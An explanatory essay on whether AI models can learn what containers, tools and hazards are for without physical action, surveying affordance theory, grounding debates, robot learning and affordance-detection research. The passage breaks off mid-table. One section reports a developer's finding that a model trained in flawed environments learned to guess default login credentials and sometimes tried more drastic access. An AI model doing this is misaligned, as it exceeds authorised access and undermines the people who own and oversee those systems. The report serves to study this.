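# Can AI models learn what things are for without acting? Containers, tools, hazards and the goals that depend on them

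## What function-based concepts are and what counts as training without action

A function-based concept groups things by what people can do with them or what they do to people. Container, tool and hazard are function-based concepts, whereas red, wooden and spherical group things by color, material or shape. People rely on function-based concepts whenever they tell each other, and now AI systems, what they want done. Researchers disagree about how a machine could learn these concepts. Some hold that it has to act and see what happens, others that reading and watching are enough, and others that after a lot of watching it needs only a little action.

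It is hard to list in advance which objects satisfy everyday instructions such as "put the soup in a container", "find something to open this tin" and "leave nothing dangerous on the floor". Containers for soup include bowls, pans and jars, but also a vacuum flask, a freezer bag and a hollowed-out loaf, which share no shape or material. A colander doesn't qualify, although it has the shape of a bowl and the metal of a pan. A tin opener will open the tin, but so will a strong knife, or a concrete step if somebody rubs the rim against it long enough to wear through the seam. What counts as dangerous on the floor depends on who is about to come in. A grape can choke a one-year-old and a loose rug can trip a person who walks with a frame, while the adult who gave the instruction may step over both without noticing.

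### Affordances, and the agents they belong to

An affordance is an action that an object or place makes possible for a particular agent, as a chair makes sitting possible for an adult. The psychologist James J. Gibson, who coined the word, describes affordances in *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of a 1979 book on visual perception, as what the environment "offers the animal", "either for good or ill". The chapter's main example is a seat. A surface affords support if it is nearly horizontal, nearly flat, large enough for the animal and rigid enough for its weight. If it is also knee-high, it affords sitting. A ledge, a stool and a couch all qualify, whatever their colour and texture. But a surface that is knee-high for an adult is not knee-high for a child, and the surface of a pond supports a water bug but not a heavy animal.

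Affordances are relative to the actor, but they are not subjective. A postbox affords posting a letter to anyone who writes letters in a place with a postal service, and on Gibson's account this remains true on days when nobody has a letter to post. Gibson was correcting the Gestalt psychologist Kurt Koffka, who held that the postbox attracts an observer only while the observer needs it. Instructions depend on Gibson's steadier notion, under which an empty jar is a container even when nobody is using it, and bleach is a hazard before anybody drinks it.

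Gibson also denied that perceiving an affordance means classifying an object. A stone can be a missile, a paperweight or a hammer, and a person can know what it can do regardless of what they call it. Having a function-based concept requires more than Gibson's perceiver needs, because it means classifying things by an affordance or a family of affordances.

A later account, by the philosopher Anthony Chemero, treats affordances as relations between an animal's abilities and features of its surroundings. For an AI system, it is unclear whose abilities count. Gibson says a child first perceives what things afford her own body and must then learn what they afford other people. A model asked to clear the floor starts at the later stage, because the grape could choke a person but not the model.

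When people call something a container, a tool or a hazard, they usually leave some conditions unstated. A container holds particular contents for a particular time under particular handling. A string bag holds oranges but not rice, a paper cup holds coffee for an hour but goes soft by the next day, and an open bowl holds soup on a table but spills it in a rucksack. Gibson mentions containers only in passing, but his point about seats applies to them too: whether an object can serve as a seat depends on the animal's body, and whether it can serve as a container depends largely on the contents.

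A tool extends what an agent can do. In Gibson's example, a chimpanzee behind bars uses a stick as an extension of its arm to rake in a banana. It would not help if the banana were already within reach, or if the animal could not grip the stick. So whether an object is a tool depends on both the agent and the task.

Whether something is a hazard depends on the body it could harm and often on the kind of contact. A knife affords cutting and being cut, a fire affords warming and burning, and a metal object that is otherwise safe to grasp gives a shock when it carries current. Some hazards also look safe. Gibson lists quicksand mistaken for sand, acid mistaken for water, and a closed glass door mistaken for an open doorway. A learner that knew only how dangerous things usually look would not recognize these hazards.

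### Four tests of having the concept

Researchers can test in at least four ways whether a learner has a concept such as "container", and passing one test does not guarantee passing another. The tests can give different results for a sieve, a cupped hand or a cracked jar, since each holds some things for some time.

The easiest test is naming ordinary cases, such as calling jars and bowls "containers". A learner can get many of these right from appearance and common word use. A cracked jar is a more informative test because people still call it a jar even though it leaks, so a learner that relies on the name will use it to hold soup.

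Predicting outcomes requires more knowledge. Water runs through the sieve, but potatoes stay in it. The cupped hand holds water briefly before it leaks between the fingers. In the cracked jar, the water level falls to the lowest point of the crack and stops, so a jar with a short crack near the rim may still hold most of a portion.

To act successfully, the learner has to carry water across a room in cupped hands, which takes tight fingers, level palms and some speed. It may spill the water despite correctly predicting the leak, or carry it well without being able to say anything about the task. Failures on this test are hard to interpret because either clumsy hands or a poor concept can cause a spill.

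The last test uses unfamiliar cases, for which the learner has neither an example nor a habit. Does a sieve hold water if it is lined with cling film? What if the water is ice? Will the cracked jar hold hot soup if the crack is sealed with candle wax? This test bears most directly on instructions, which tend to go wrong in cases their writers did not foresee.

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text, so it can take these tests only in words unless someone connects it to a robot. Farzulla (2026), in *Context-Dependent Affordance Reports in Vision-Language Models*, calls these written answers affordance reports to distinguish them from physical feasibility, perception and action. In one example, a model received the same photograph of a dining table with two prompts. Given a neutral prompt, it described a flat surface for meals, work or socialising. When asked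 for a security professional's view, it gave the table's use as "Barrier". Both are real uses of a table, but neither answer shows that the model knows how long the table would hold a door shut.

Reports also change when the question is reworded. Farzulla gave two VLMs 48 images and varied the model's assigned role, the wording of the question and the random seed. Changing the role altered one model's answers slightly more than rewording the question did, but the error bars did not clearly separate the difference from zero. Rewording altered the other model's answers more. In an earlier version of the study, Farzulla interpreted low overlap between answers given in different roles as a sign of how much affordances depend on context. Farzulla withdrew that interpretation in the revision, partly because 363 of one model's 3,213 readable answers were empty lists, which the original analysis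 had scored as having no words in common with any other answer.

### Kinds of training data

Passive data are text, images or video that the learner did not influence, including recordings of other agents acting. Interaction means that the learner chooses actions, observes their results and learns from them. There are several steps between learning from text alone and learning by physically handling objects, and the table illustrates them with the example of a cracked jar.

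| Kind of data | What it might hold about a cracked jar | Who chose the action |
|---|---|---|
| Text | A complaint that the jar leaked over the shelf overnight | The owner of the jar |
| Still image | A photograph in which the crack is just visible | Usually nobody: no action appears |
| Video of others acting | Somebody fills the jar and a puddle spreads | The person on film |
| Recording with the actions labelled | The same scene, with the hand's position and grip force at each moment | The demonstrator |
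| The learner's own interaction | The learner fills the jar, watches the level fall, turns the jar and tries again | The learner |

A video of a hand closing around an egg does not directly show how hard the hand presses. A recording with labelled actions can include that force. To make such recordings, a person often steers a robot arm by remote control while a computer logs the camera images and the commands sent to the arm. A model trained on these logs chose none of the actions, so the logs are passive data for it even though they record actions.

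Video of other people needs more care, because the learner is passive but the people on film intervene. An intervention, usually written do(X = x), sets a variable from outside so that its effect can be observed. When a cook on film tips pasta and boiling water into a colander, the cook intervenes by choosing what goes in and when, and the camera records what comes out. A model trained on the film has no control over the order of the frames and cannot test the same colander with flour. It still gets far more information than it would from footage of a kitchen where nobody touches anything, because the film shows the results of the cook's interventions.

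The cook, however, knows what colanders do. People don't pour soup into one if they want to keep it, so films seldom show the failures that would reveal the limits of the concept, except in accidents and demonstrations. Recipes have the same gap, because they record what a competent cook did and rarely include what every competent cook avoids.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the European Union's AI Act, puts the model's training data at more than ten trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of text, more than a billion images and more than a million hours of video. The hours of video overstate how much footage of pouring and cutting the model was trained on. OpenAI says that the training data represent this material partly "through transcripts, captions, or metadata", so for some of those hours the model may have had only a narrator's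 words about what was happening.

OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra on some users' exchanges with products such as ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, subject to their privacy settings. GPT-6 Astra's predecessors wrote one side of those exchanges, so for GPT-6 Astra the exchanges are recordings of other agents and count as passive data.

### What current models have learned by trial and error

Few frontier models are purely passive learners any longer. After a first stage on collected data, developers put a model through reinforcement learning: the model tries something, a grader scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of a single model, states that production training includes "reinforcement learning in GUI computer use settings". GUI stands for graphical user interface,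 so the model practises on a desktop with windows, buttons and menus. (Anthropic calls these practice environments containers, in the software sense of an isolated system. No soup is involved.)

One episode in that document illustrates what a model can learn by acting. A small fraction of the practice tasks opened on a login screen without giving the model a suitable password, and training on them favoured guessing common credentials, such as "admin" with "admin123". Anthropic then tested for the habit in environments that had not shown this flaw. Mythos 5.1 tried to guess credentials in every run, and in about a fifth of runs it attempted something more drastic. In Gibson's terms, the model treated a login screen as affording entry by guesswork, a use the screen's designers never intended. The other production Claude models in the comparison also guessed in every run, so the result does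 not isolate the effect of this training run, but Anthropic concluded that the behaviour had generalised. It judged that around half of its computer-use environments either rewarded such shortcuts or made them possible, and it removed those environments from future training runs until it could improve them.

Other developers train in similar ways. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding agent trained in about 120,000 environments, with gains that carried over to mathematics and general reasoning. Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a scheduler that runs thousands of sandboxes, or sealed-off software environments, in parallel. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that training teaches its reasoning models to "try different strategies, and recognize their mistakes". That passage is about how a model thinks before it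 answers, which involves less interaction than operating a desktop because the only response to an attempt may be a score.

Software has its own containers, tools and hazards. A folder holds files, a script extends what its user can do, and a careless delete command can destroy both. A model can learn all this by acting in software, but it cannot learn there that a jar leaks. Most frontier models seem to lack physical action. On the form it completed, OpenAI did not tick the box for data other than text, images, audio and video, where a company could declare records of touch, force or robot movement. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists robotics models as a separate family from the general Gemini models. Even a model in that family may not produce movement itself. Google DeepMind (2026) describes Gemini Robotics-ER 2 as a VLM that takes text, images, video and audio as input and outputs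 text, which another system has to turn into motion.

The line between training with and without action is becoming less clear. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a model released in November 2026, says that the model "can manipulate environments in robotics". This describes an ability but doesn't show whether the model was trained with real or simulated robots. Developers publish only outlines of their training data, so the claim that most models have never learned from physical action rests partly on those outlines not mentioning it.

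## The case that use has to be learned by acting

Some psychologists, philosophers and AI researchers hold that a learner must act to find out what things are for. Ecological psychologists, who build on Gibson's work, start from the premise that affordances depend on the agent's body. A language model has no body, so on this view it has only second-hand reports of what things do for others. Chemero states this conclusion in the title of a 2023 comment on large language models (LLMs), *LLMs differ from human cognition because they are not embodied*. The University of Cincinnati's *AI not intelligent like its maker* (2023) quotes him as saying that such models "don't actually know what the things they say mean". *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) says that enactivists, a neighbouring school, hold that "perception consists in perceptually guided action".

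Grounded-cognition theorists, including the psychologists Lawrence Barsalou and Arthur Glenberg, claim that understanding a word partly reactivates the brain states involved in experiencing the thing it names. *Building semantic memory from embodied and distributional language experience* (Davis and Yee, 2021) gives the example of coffee, where those are the states involved in touching, smelling, seeing and drinking it. *It takes a body to understand the world*, an article in The Conversation by Glenberg and Cameron Jones, argues that because people know how a paper sandwich wrapper feels and what it weighs, they also know they could scrunch it into a ball for a game of hoops or cover their hair with it.

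Brain evidence gives this view modest support. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which impairs movement, have trouble with the meanings of action words. But damage to motor areas does not completely remove the ability to identify a hammer. Davis and Yee attribute this to people also knowing hammers by sight, sound and language. All these patients learned about hammers when their hands worked normally, so their difficulties are evidence about where adults store such knowledge, but do not show whether they could have acquired it another way.

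Among AI researchers, Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) made this case in *Experience Grounds Language*. They describe five widening scopes of what a learner can draw on: a small curated collection of text, the text of the internet, perception, embodiment and social life. They argue that nobody can learn language from the radio (their stand-in for internet text) or from a television. They predicted that a learner with endless hours of video would probably fail to say whether a ceramic or a paper plate makes the better frisbee, because it "cannot test novel hypotheses by intervention and action in the world". A correct answer from a current model would not refute them, because their paper put the question, and a hint about lift, into text that a model could have learned from.

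### Necessary, or only quicker

Defenders of this view often conflate two claims. The first is that action is necessary, so no amount of text, images or video would give a learner the concept. The second is that action is quicker, because a learner that can try things can go straight to the case it is unsure about. A child with one plate of each kind can settle the frisbee question in two throws, while someone who can only watch has to wait for a film in which a person throws both. But such a film may exist, and a developer's training data may include it, so the child's speed supports only the second claim.

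The difference matters for models that learn mostly from passive data, because more of that data can make up for a lack of action if acting is only a faster way to learn, but not if it is necessary.

Some enactivists would say that knowing what a hammer is for consists in being able to use one, so a model without hands lacks the concept by definition. That is a coherent way to use the word "concept", but it doesn't help us predict how the model will answer a question or carry out an instruction. A learner needs a body to carry water in cupped hands. We need experiments to find out whether it must have had a body to predict that the water will leak, or to judge whether a lined sieve would hold water when it has never encountered one.

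### Words defined by other words

In the 1990 paper *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagines a person who has to learn Chinese as a first language using only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each string of characters the person looks up leads to more characters, and eventually back to the first. Even if every entry is correct, the person never learns what any character stands for, because they started without knowing any and the dictionary links characters only to other characters.

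Harnad allows that someone might just manage to learn Chinese as a second language from a Chinese-only dictionary, as codebreakers have managed to decipher ancient scripts. But codebreakers draw on a first language and experience of the world, both of which a system given only words lacks. Such a system could link "colander" to "bowl" and "bowl" to "container" without connecting any of these words to the objects they name.

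His solution relies on the senses. The learner first keeps copies of what objects project onto its sense organs, which let it judge how alike two things are. It then learns detectors for the features that separate members of a category from things it might confuse with them, and attaches a name to each detector. After that, it can learn more words from sentences. For example, a learner that can already detect bowls and holes can learn "colander" by being told that a colander is a bowl with holes.

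This remedy is also the best reply to anyone who uses the argument to show that a model has to act, because it requires only perception. A VLM that has learned from captioned photographs already has some link between words and what things look like. An ecological psychologist can answer that detectors based on appearance fail for function-based concepts, since a freezer bag and a hollowed-out loaf share no visible feature, only the fact that both hold soup when somebody pours it in. That is true, but a film of somebody pouring the soup would show it. Harnad does mention "a history of behavioral interactions" as part of what connects a detector to its objects, but the dictionary example doesn't depend on it, so the argument shows at most that perception is necessary.

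The argument is also about meaning, and a system may perform well without having any. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), Harnad tells GPT-4 that he is preparing a talk on whether language models understand, and that his answer will be no. His second question is how they can perform so remarkably without understanding. Someone who wants soup kept off the shelf may care more about that question than about whether the models understand.

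### What goes without saying

The philosopher Paul Grice described conversation as a cooperative activity in which speakers follow maxims, such as giving as much information as the exchange requires and no more. Lake and Murphy (2020), in *Word meaning in minds and machines*, give an example of how much this lets people leave out. Marjorie tells Todd that she can't come to a reception because of Fred. When Todd asks who Fred is, she says he is her dog. She doesn't add that dogs need food and time outside and dislike long hours alone, because Todd knows this.

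The maxim, applied to everything people have written, gives an argument against learning from text. Writers leave out what they expect readers to know. They can most safely expect readers to know what anybody with a body learns in early childhood, such as that an upturned cup empties, a wet floor is slippery, and a string will pull a toy but won't push it. People therefore write least about the knowledge they share most widely, and a learner that has only their writing will have too little of it. Bisk and colleagues call this reporting bias and trace it chiefly to perception, since people don't write down what they assume others also see and hear.

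Researchers can check real corpora to see how much is missing, but the argument already has a weakness. The facts that speakers leave out still affect what they say. Marjorie's answer explains her absence only if dogs need looking after, so a model that learns to predict such answers benefits from learning that premise. Similarly, "she took the soup in a flask so that it would still be hot at noon" carries information about flasks and the other containers she might have used. Some writers also address people who don't already know these facts. Warning labels, accident reports and advice for new parents spell out a good deal that adults never tell each other.

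Bisk and colleagues themselves offer another reply, that video reduces the bias. A camera in a kitchen records the cups standing the right way up whether or not anyone thinks this worth mentioning. Video still shows few failures, but the Gricean argument is about what speakers leave out, and a learner can pick up much of that by watching. The argument gives a reason to expect learning from text to be slow, but it doesn't show that the learner has to act.

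### What a picture leaves out

Weight, friction, strength and heat often don't change how a thing looks. A cast-iron pan straight from the oven can look just like one from the cupboard. If both send the same light to the camera, no amount of training on photographs will let a model tell which one will burn a hand, but touching them would show the difference immediately. Much of what determines whether something will work as a container or a tool is hidden in the same way, such as whether the bottom of a wet paper bag will hold or the head of a hammer is loose.

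Bisk and colleagues illustrate the point by asking whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. A learner with only text may know that oranges and baseballs both roll. One that watches video may notice that the orange is easier to squeeze, but may misjudge how much force each needs, because people treat baseballs much more roughly. A learner that has handled all three knows that the orange and the baseball can be handled similarly because they have similar weight and texture, while the orange and the banana both have peel and can be eaten.

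The way people handle objects can reveal hidden properties. Someone carrying a full bucket leans to the other side, and a cook reaches for a cloth before touching a hot pan. *VLAff* (2026) describes a model trained on first-person video of people handling objects to predict where to touch an object, how to grasp it and what path to move it along. Robots using its predictions succeeded in 68.0% of real-world attempts, against 52.0% for a rival system, VidBot. The model predicts contact, grip and motion, which people's hands show directly, but not weight or friction, which a learner would have to infer from posture, speed and slips.

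How people handle an object can also mislead a model that learns by watching, because it reflects what they want and fear as well as what the object can withstand. People are rough with baseballs because of the game they play with them, and they may carry a sturdy but expensive vase as if it were fragile. Whether more footage can always separate these influences is a question for causal theory.

Another reply accepts that looks are not enough but questions what follows for training. A removal man with thirty years' experience still has to nudge a taped box to tell whether it holds books or pillows. So the example of the two pans shows that an agent sometimes has to act on the object in front of it, or ask somebody who has, but not that the agent must have learned the concept by acting. Experience does teach the man what a heavy box feels like when it resists, and a model that had never received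 any signal of force could not interpret that feeling. But such a model lacks a sense, and recordings from a force-sensing glove worn by somebody else could supply the missing signal while the model remained a passive learner.

### How robots learn affordances by trial

Roboticists have turned learning by action into a working procedure. The robot picks a point on an object and tries an action there, such as a pull at a certain angle, while a camera or simulator records the result. After many trials, a neural network learns to predict from the image, the point and the action whether an attempt will succeed. The robot can then use these predictions to rank untried actions on new objects.

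Agrawal, Nair and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Poke by Poking*, had a robot poke 16 different objects on a table more than 100,000 times, over more than 400 hours. For each poke they kept the image before, the image after, and the poke's location, angle and length. They then trained a network to make two predictions at once:

x̂ₜ₊₁ = F(xₜ, uₜ)  and  ûₜ = G(xₜ, xₜ₊₁)

Here x is the network's compressed description of an image, u is the poke, and a hat marks a prediction. The forward model F predicts what a poke will do. The inverse model G predicts which poke would turn one scene into another. If the network learned its descriptions by training F alone, it could predict perfectly by describing every image as zero. Training G alongside F prevents this, because the descriptions then have to keep whatever the poke changed.

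The robot learned to push objects, including a cup unlike anything in its training set, much farther than a single poke could move them. It also beat a simple program that located objects but ignored their shape. Shape matters because it affects where to push. A hammer, for example, moves reliably when the robot pokes it where the head meets the handle. The robot could not steer an object around an obstacle, which Agrawal and colleagues attribute to its planning only one poke ahead.

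Random trials waste a lot of effort. Mo, Guibas and colleagues (2021), in *Where2Act*, moved the procedure into a simulator, where a floating gripper tried six kinds of push and pull on 972 objects with moving parts, such as cabinets with drawers. Only 1% of random pulls moved anything, because most of a cabinet's surface offers nothing to pull. For each trial the network predicted a probability of success s, and the simulator returned an outcome r, which was 1 for success and 0 for failure. The training penalty was

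−[r log s + (1 − r) log(1 − s)]

which is small when the network is confident and right, and large when it is confident and wrong. Mo and colleagues then let the network choose half of its new trials by favouring the places where it expected success, so that it practised more on handles and knobs. The share of successful trials rose as training went on, and the network's predictions carried over to categories of object that it had not trained on.

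Mo and colleagues also give two reasons for not training the network on videos of people. A human hand differs from a robot's gripper, so someone has to translate the demonstration for the robot. A learner that watches people open drawers also sees few failed attempts. A robot that pulls at random fails about 99 times for every success, and it can learn the limits of what can be pulled from those failures.

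Both projects show that records of trials are good training data, but not that the learner has to do the acting. Agrawal and colleagues' robot poked at random, so a second network could have learned the same lessons from its log. Mo and colleagues' network chose its own trials, which makes learning quicker, but those trials would also be useful to another network afterwards. Something with the right kind of gripper still has to carry out the trials.

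### Acting and watching compared

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *ART*, tested how much it helps a robot to know where people touch objects. They collected 3D models of 2,137 objects, and human annotators marked where a person would touch each one to grasp, push, drag or lean it. They also used simulation to find where a gripper would succeed on the same objects. The two sets of areas overlapped poorly. People can lay a palm on one side of an object, whereas a gripper often needs two opposite points. The researchers then ran 480 trials per method with a real robot arm and 12 objects, four of them absent from the training data. The table gives the success rates, and the split between familiar and new objects is calculated from their results for each object.

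| What the robot had to go on | Eight objects from the training data | Four new objects | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human marks only | 58% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Gripper labels only | 77% | 59% | 70.8% |
| Both | 85% | 89% | 86.5% |

On familiar objects, the gripper labels helped far more than the human marks. On new objects that advantage almost vanished, and only the two together worked well. In tests on whole categories missing from the training data, extra gripper labels hardly helped a network that had no human marks. On three of the four measures, a network with the marks and a quarter of the labels beat every rival method trained on all the labels. The claim that action is quicker fits these results better than the claim that it is necessary, although here it was passive information, the human marks, that reduced the number of trials.

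Strictly speaking, the network learned passively from both the annotators' marks and the gripper labels. The annotators had spent their lives handling things, so their marks reflect a great deal of action. The gripper labels came from a few demonstrations that people steered by remote control and software then multiplied in simulation, and the network chose none of those trials. The experiment therefore measures the value of data about the right body, in this case the gripper.

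Robots that learn from their own attempts also improve a lot. *Learning from Failure* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two robots on seven real tasks. When trained to copy human demonstrations, they succeeded 40% of the time on average. A failed attempt doesn't reveal what would have worked, so the system proposed alternative actions at the point of failure, predicted the outcome of each and trained on the most promising. Success rose to 81%. The models making these predictions learned first from videos of people and then from robot trials, because the videos contained too few of the failures that robots produce. *A²-VLA* (2026) reports a similar gain with tools. Its system tested and revised its guesses about tools in simulation, then succeeded in 46.0% of real attempts with the tools used in its demonstrations. The general robot model it was built on succeeded in 22.0%. In both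 studies the weaker system had less information as well as less practice, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from acting.

*Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of acting. The researchers showed an eight-billion-parameter vision language model simulated stacks of coloured blocks. One copy of the model learned by trial. It answered, for example, how far to move a block, and received a reward that depended on whether the resulting tower would stand. The other copy learned from correct answers. Both saw 10,000 images per task. The researchers expected the copy that learned by trial to cope better with new tasks.

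Learning by trial did not, on the whole, work better than learning from answers. After training to judge whether towers were stable, the copy of the model that learned by trial scored 0.943 on new examples, while the copy that learned from answers scored 0.969. On photographs of real wooden towers the two scored 0.60 and 0.59, below the human average. Neither transferred its skill reliably to related tasks. Learning by trial did help in one case, where the copies practised centring the top block and were then tested on judging stability. The copy that learned by trial scored 0.788 and the other scored 0.624, where guessing gives 0.5. In another case the copy that learned by trial did much worse, partly because it kept giving two numbers when the new task asked for one.

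These results are evidence against the idea that any kind of trial and error will produce a general grasp of physical things, and learning by acting was not even quicker in these experiments. They are weaker evidence against Gibson's followers, who have a richer kind of action in mind. In most of the experiments, the model made a single move, received a score and never saw the tower fall. A variant with three pictures showed the model the results of two earlier moves, but the model had not chosen those moves, and transfer did not improve. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues leave open the possibility that acting helps only over long sequences, in which the learner sees the result of each move before choosing the next.

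## The case that watching and reading are enough

The opposing view starts from the fact that people have already tried many things and recorded what happened, in recipes, repair manuals, accident reports, product reviews and home videos. No single learner could repeat all those trials, and nobody would want it to repeat the dangerous ones. Most people who know that bleach is poisonous learned it from a label or a parent. On this view, a model that predicts such records well must represent what things are for, because that affects what comes next in the record.

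### How prediction could teach function

The oldest version of the argument is the distributional hypothesis from linguistics, which says that words in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. The linguist Zellig Harris defined a word's distribution as all the environments in which it occurs, and J. R. Firth popularised the idea in the 1950s with a remark about judging words by the company they keep. Word2vec, released by Google researchers in 2013, put the idea into practice by giving each word a vector, a list of numbers based on the words around it.

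Grouping words by context suits function-based concepts rather well. People write about filling, sealing, emptying and spilling both freezer bags and vacuum flasks, so a learner that groups words this way has some chance of putting containers together, and a better chance than one that groups photographs by shape and colour. But colanders appear in much the same contexts as bowls, because both turn up in kitchens and people pour things into both.

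Predicting the next word is more demanding than grouping words. After "she poured the soup into the colander", a good predictor should expect a mess, and after "she poured the soup into the bowl" it should expect a spoon. For each word, a language model in training pays a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose that a lazy model tracks only the general topic C, and that a better one also works out from the same text whether the vessel has holes, F. Even at its best, the lazy model pays an extra average penalty of

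H(W | C) − H(W | C, F) = I(W; F | C)

Here W is the next word, H is the average uncertainty about it, and I is the information that F adds once the model has C. The extra penalty is positive whenever knowing about the holes would help predict the text, so training rewards a model for representing them.

A model could reduce its training loss by memorising that colanders drain, but people also write about lined sieves, frozen soup and blocked drains, and the combinations soon outnumber what a model can memorise. A representation of holes, liquids and solids covers them more compactly. The training data also includes records of people running experiments, which might even teach a model how to discover causes for itself.

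The argument has two gaps. The penalty is an average over everything people write, and very few sentences depend on how high up a jar the crack is, so learning this may barely reduce the penalty. The formula also concerns what people write, which only indirectly reflects how jars behave. If people nearly always behave the same way around an object, a model can predict them by learning the habit without learning the reason for it. The same problem comes up with pictures, where researchers have more ways to study it.

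### Marking where an action can go

In affordance detection, also called affordance grounding, a model receives an image and the name of an action, and marks the pixels where somebody could apply that action. Its output is usually a heat map with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. In a picture of a knife, it should mark the blade for "cut" and the handle for "hold".

Researchers at first labelled the parts of objects by hand. UMD, a dataset from 2015, has 30,000 images but only 17 kinds of object and seven affordances. In *Learning Affordance Grounding from Exocentric Images* (2022), Luo, Zhai and colleagues replaced the hand-drawn training labels with photographs of people using things. Their dataset, AGD20K, has 20,061 of these photographs, 3,755 pictures that focus on an object, and 36 affordances. The network is trained with weak supervision, which here means that each image is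 labelled with an action but not with where in the image to look.

The network learns to name the action in both kinds of picture, while training also pulls its descriptions of the two kinds together. To get a heat map, Luo and colleagues then trace which regions contributed to the answer:

Y = Σᵢ wᵢDᵢ

Each Dᵢ is a grid showing how strongly one learned feature responds across the image, and wᵢ is that feature's weight in the action's score. If the network recognizes "swing" partly from the long grip of a racket, the grip lights up, even in a picture with no player.

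For testing, annotators place points on the picture of the object, and software blurs the points into a heat map. Three measures compare this map, Q, with the model's prediction, P. The first two scale each map so its values add up to 1.

- Kullback-Leibler divergence, KLD = Σ Qᵢ log(Qᵢ/Pᵢ), is 0 for a perfect match and grows quickly if the model gives almost nothing to pixels that the annotators' map includes.
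- Similarity, SIM = Σ min(Pᵢ, Qᵢ), is the overlap between the maps, from 0 to 1.
- Normalized scanpath saliency, NSS, takes the pixels where Q exceeds a threshold and averages (Pᵢ − μ)/σ over them, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the prediction. A score of 1 means that the model rates those pixels one standard deviation above its average.

Other benchmarks require a mask with hard edges and score it by intersection over union, which is the area that the predicted and correct masks share divided by the area that at least one of them covers.

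The hardest version of AGD20K tests models on kinds of object that were absent from training. *LOCATE* (2023) improved on Luo and colleagues' results there by finding the part that people touch in the photographs of use, then finding the matching part in the picture of the object. But a network that only has to name an action can use any clue that predicts it. Moon, Seong and Heo (2025), in *Selective Contrastive Learning for Weakly Supervised Affordance Grounding*, found that earlier models often highlighted a bicycle's frame or wheels for "ride" instead of the seat or handlebars, which the rider touches. Their method first locates the whole object, then trains the network to separate the relevant part from the background and from the parts that go with other actions. It scored better than the earlier methods, particularly on unfamiliar objects.

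### Labels from pretrained models

Large pretrained models already contain much of what the annotators knew. *UAD* (Unsupervised Affordance Distillation; Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extracts this knowledge without human-labelled training images. It combines GPT-4o, a vision-language model that can describe in words how a drawer opens by its handle, with DINOv2, a vision model trained on unlabelled images. GPT-4o takes instructions, which DINOv2 cannot, but is less dependable at picking out exact pixels. DINOv2 represents each small patch of an image as a vector, and similar parts get similar vectors.

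The procedure for making the labels has four steps:

1. Software renders 206 digital 3D objects from 14 angles each. DINOv2 describes the pixels in every view, and the system averages these descriptions at each point on the object's surface.
2. A clustering algorithm groups points with similar descriptions into regions, which might be the rim, body and handle of a mug.
3. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, picks the view that best fits the object's name. The system paints each region a different colour and shows GPT-4o the painted and unpainted pictures. GPT-4o proposes tasks for the object and chooses a colour for each, such as the colour of the mug's rim for drinking and pouring.
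4. The system compares every point on the surface with the average description of the chosen region. Points that resemble it more get higher values, and the result is a graded heat map for each view.

The 206 objects yielded 667 instructions. Tang and colleagues then trained a small network to produce the heat map from an image and an instruction. They left DINOv2 unchanged and added three layers that rescale its features according to the wording of the instruction.

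The network was trained only on renderings of single objects, but it also worked on photographs of cluttered scenes from DROID, a collection of robot recordings. Tang and colleagues scored it on these photographs by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a pixel inside the area people marked gets a higher value than one outside it. UAD scored 0.840, about the same as OpenSeeD, a general segmentation model, at 0.836. CLIP scored 0.500, the same as guessing.

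The researchers also gave a robot's control policy the heat maps, depth and position, with the heat maps replacing colour images. For each of three tasks, a person guided a real robot arm through ten demonstrations. The policy then attempted each task ten times, with an average success rate of 73% across watering a plant, opening a drawer and putting a pen in a holder. In simulation, it handled new objects and new instructions better than policies that received colour images or features from DINOv2 or CLIP.

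Nobody had to push or pull anything to produce the labels, so this is good evidence that passive data can teach a model where to act. It is weaker evidence about how to act, because the movements came from the demonstrations, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the heat maps alone don't help a robot generalise its motions. They also chose new categories that work like the old ones, so a policy trained to pour from a beer bottle had to pour from a Coke can.

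### Knowledge of parts and knowledge of verbs

UAD gets the shapes of objects from one model and their uses from another. *Probing and Bridging Geometry-Interaction Cues for Affordance Reasoning in Vision Foundation Models* (Zhang, Li and Zhang, 2026) investigates whether vision models in general show the same division. It distinguishes geometric perception, which picks out the parts that make an action possible, from interaction perception, which concerns how an agent engages with those parts.

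To measure the first, they froze several pretrained models and trained a single linear layer on each model's features to label affordances in UMD. A single linear layer can compute little beyond what the features provide, so a good score suggests the information was already there. Models that had done better on earlier tests of 3D awareness also did better here. Adding estimates of depth and surface direction helped CLIP and SigLIP, which were trained to match images with captions, but did little for DINOv2. The features of the DINO family divided objects into handles, rims and other working parts, while those of SAM, a segmentation model, mostly followed outlines.

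Researchers have found knowledge of interaction in image generators, above all in Flux. As Flux turns a sentence into a picture, a mechanism called cross-attention links each word to regions of the image. It linked verbs such as "hold" to the places where a hand and an object meet. Zhang, Li and Zhang used these links to make heat maps. They gave Flux Kontext, an editing version of the model, a picture of an object and a request such as adding a hand to hold the knife, then recorded which regions the verb was linked to. These were plausible places even when the model failed to draw the hand.

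They then combined the two kinds of model without any further training. Flux Kontext's attention to the noun locates the object. Principal component analysis, a statistical technique, splits DINOv3's features for that area into a few patterns, which tend to match parts of the object. The system picks the pattern that agrees best with the attention to the verb and merges it with that attention. The table compares the results with those of other methods on AGD20K's unfamiliar objects.

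| Method | Source of affordance training | KLD (lower is better) | SIM (higher is better) | NSS (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
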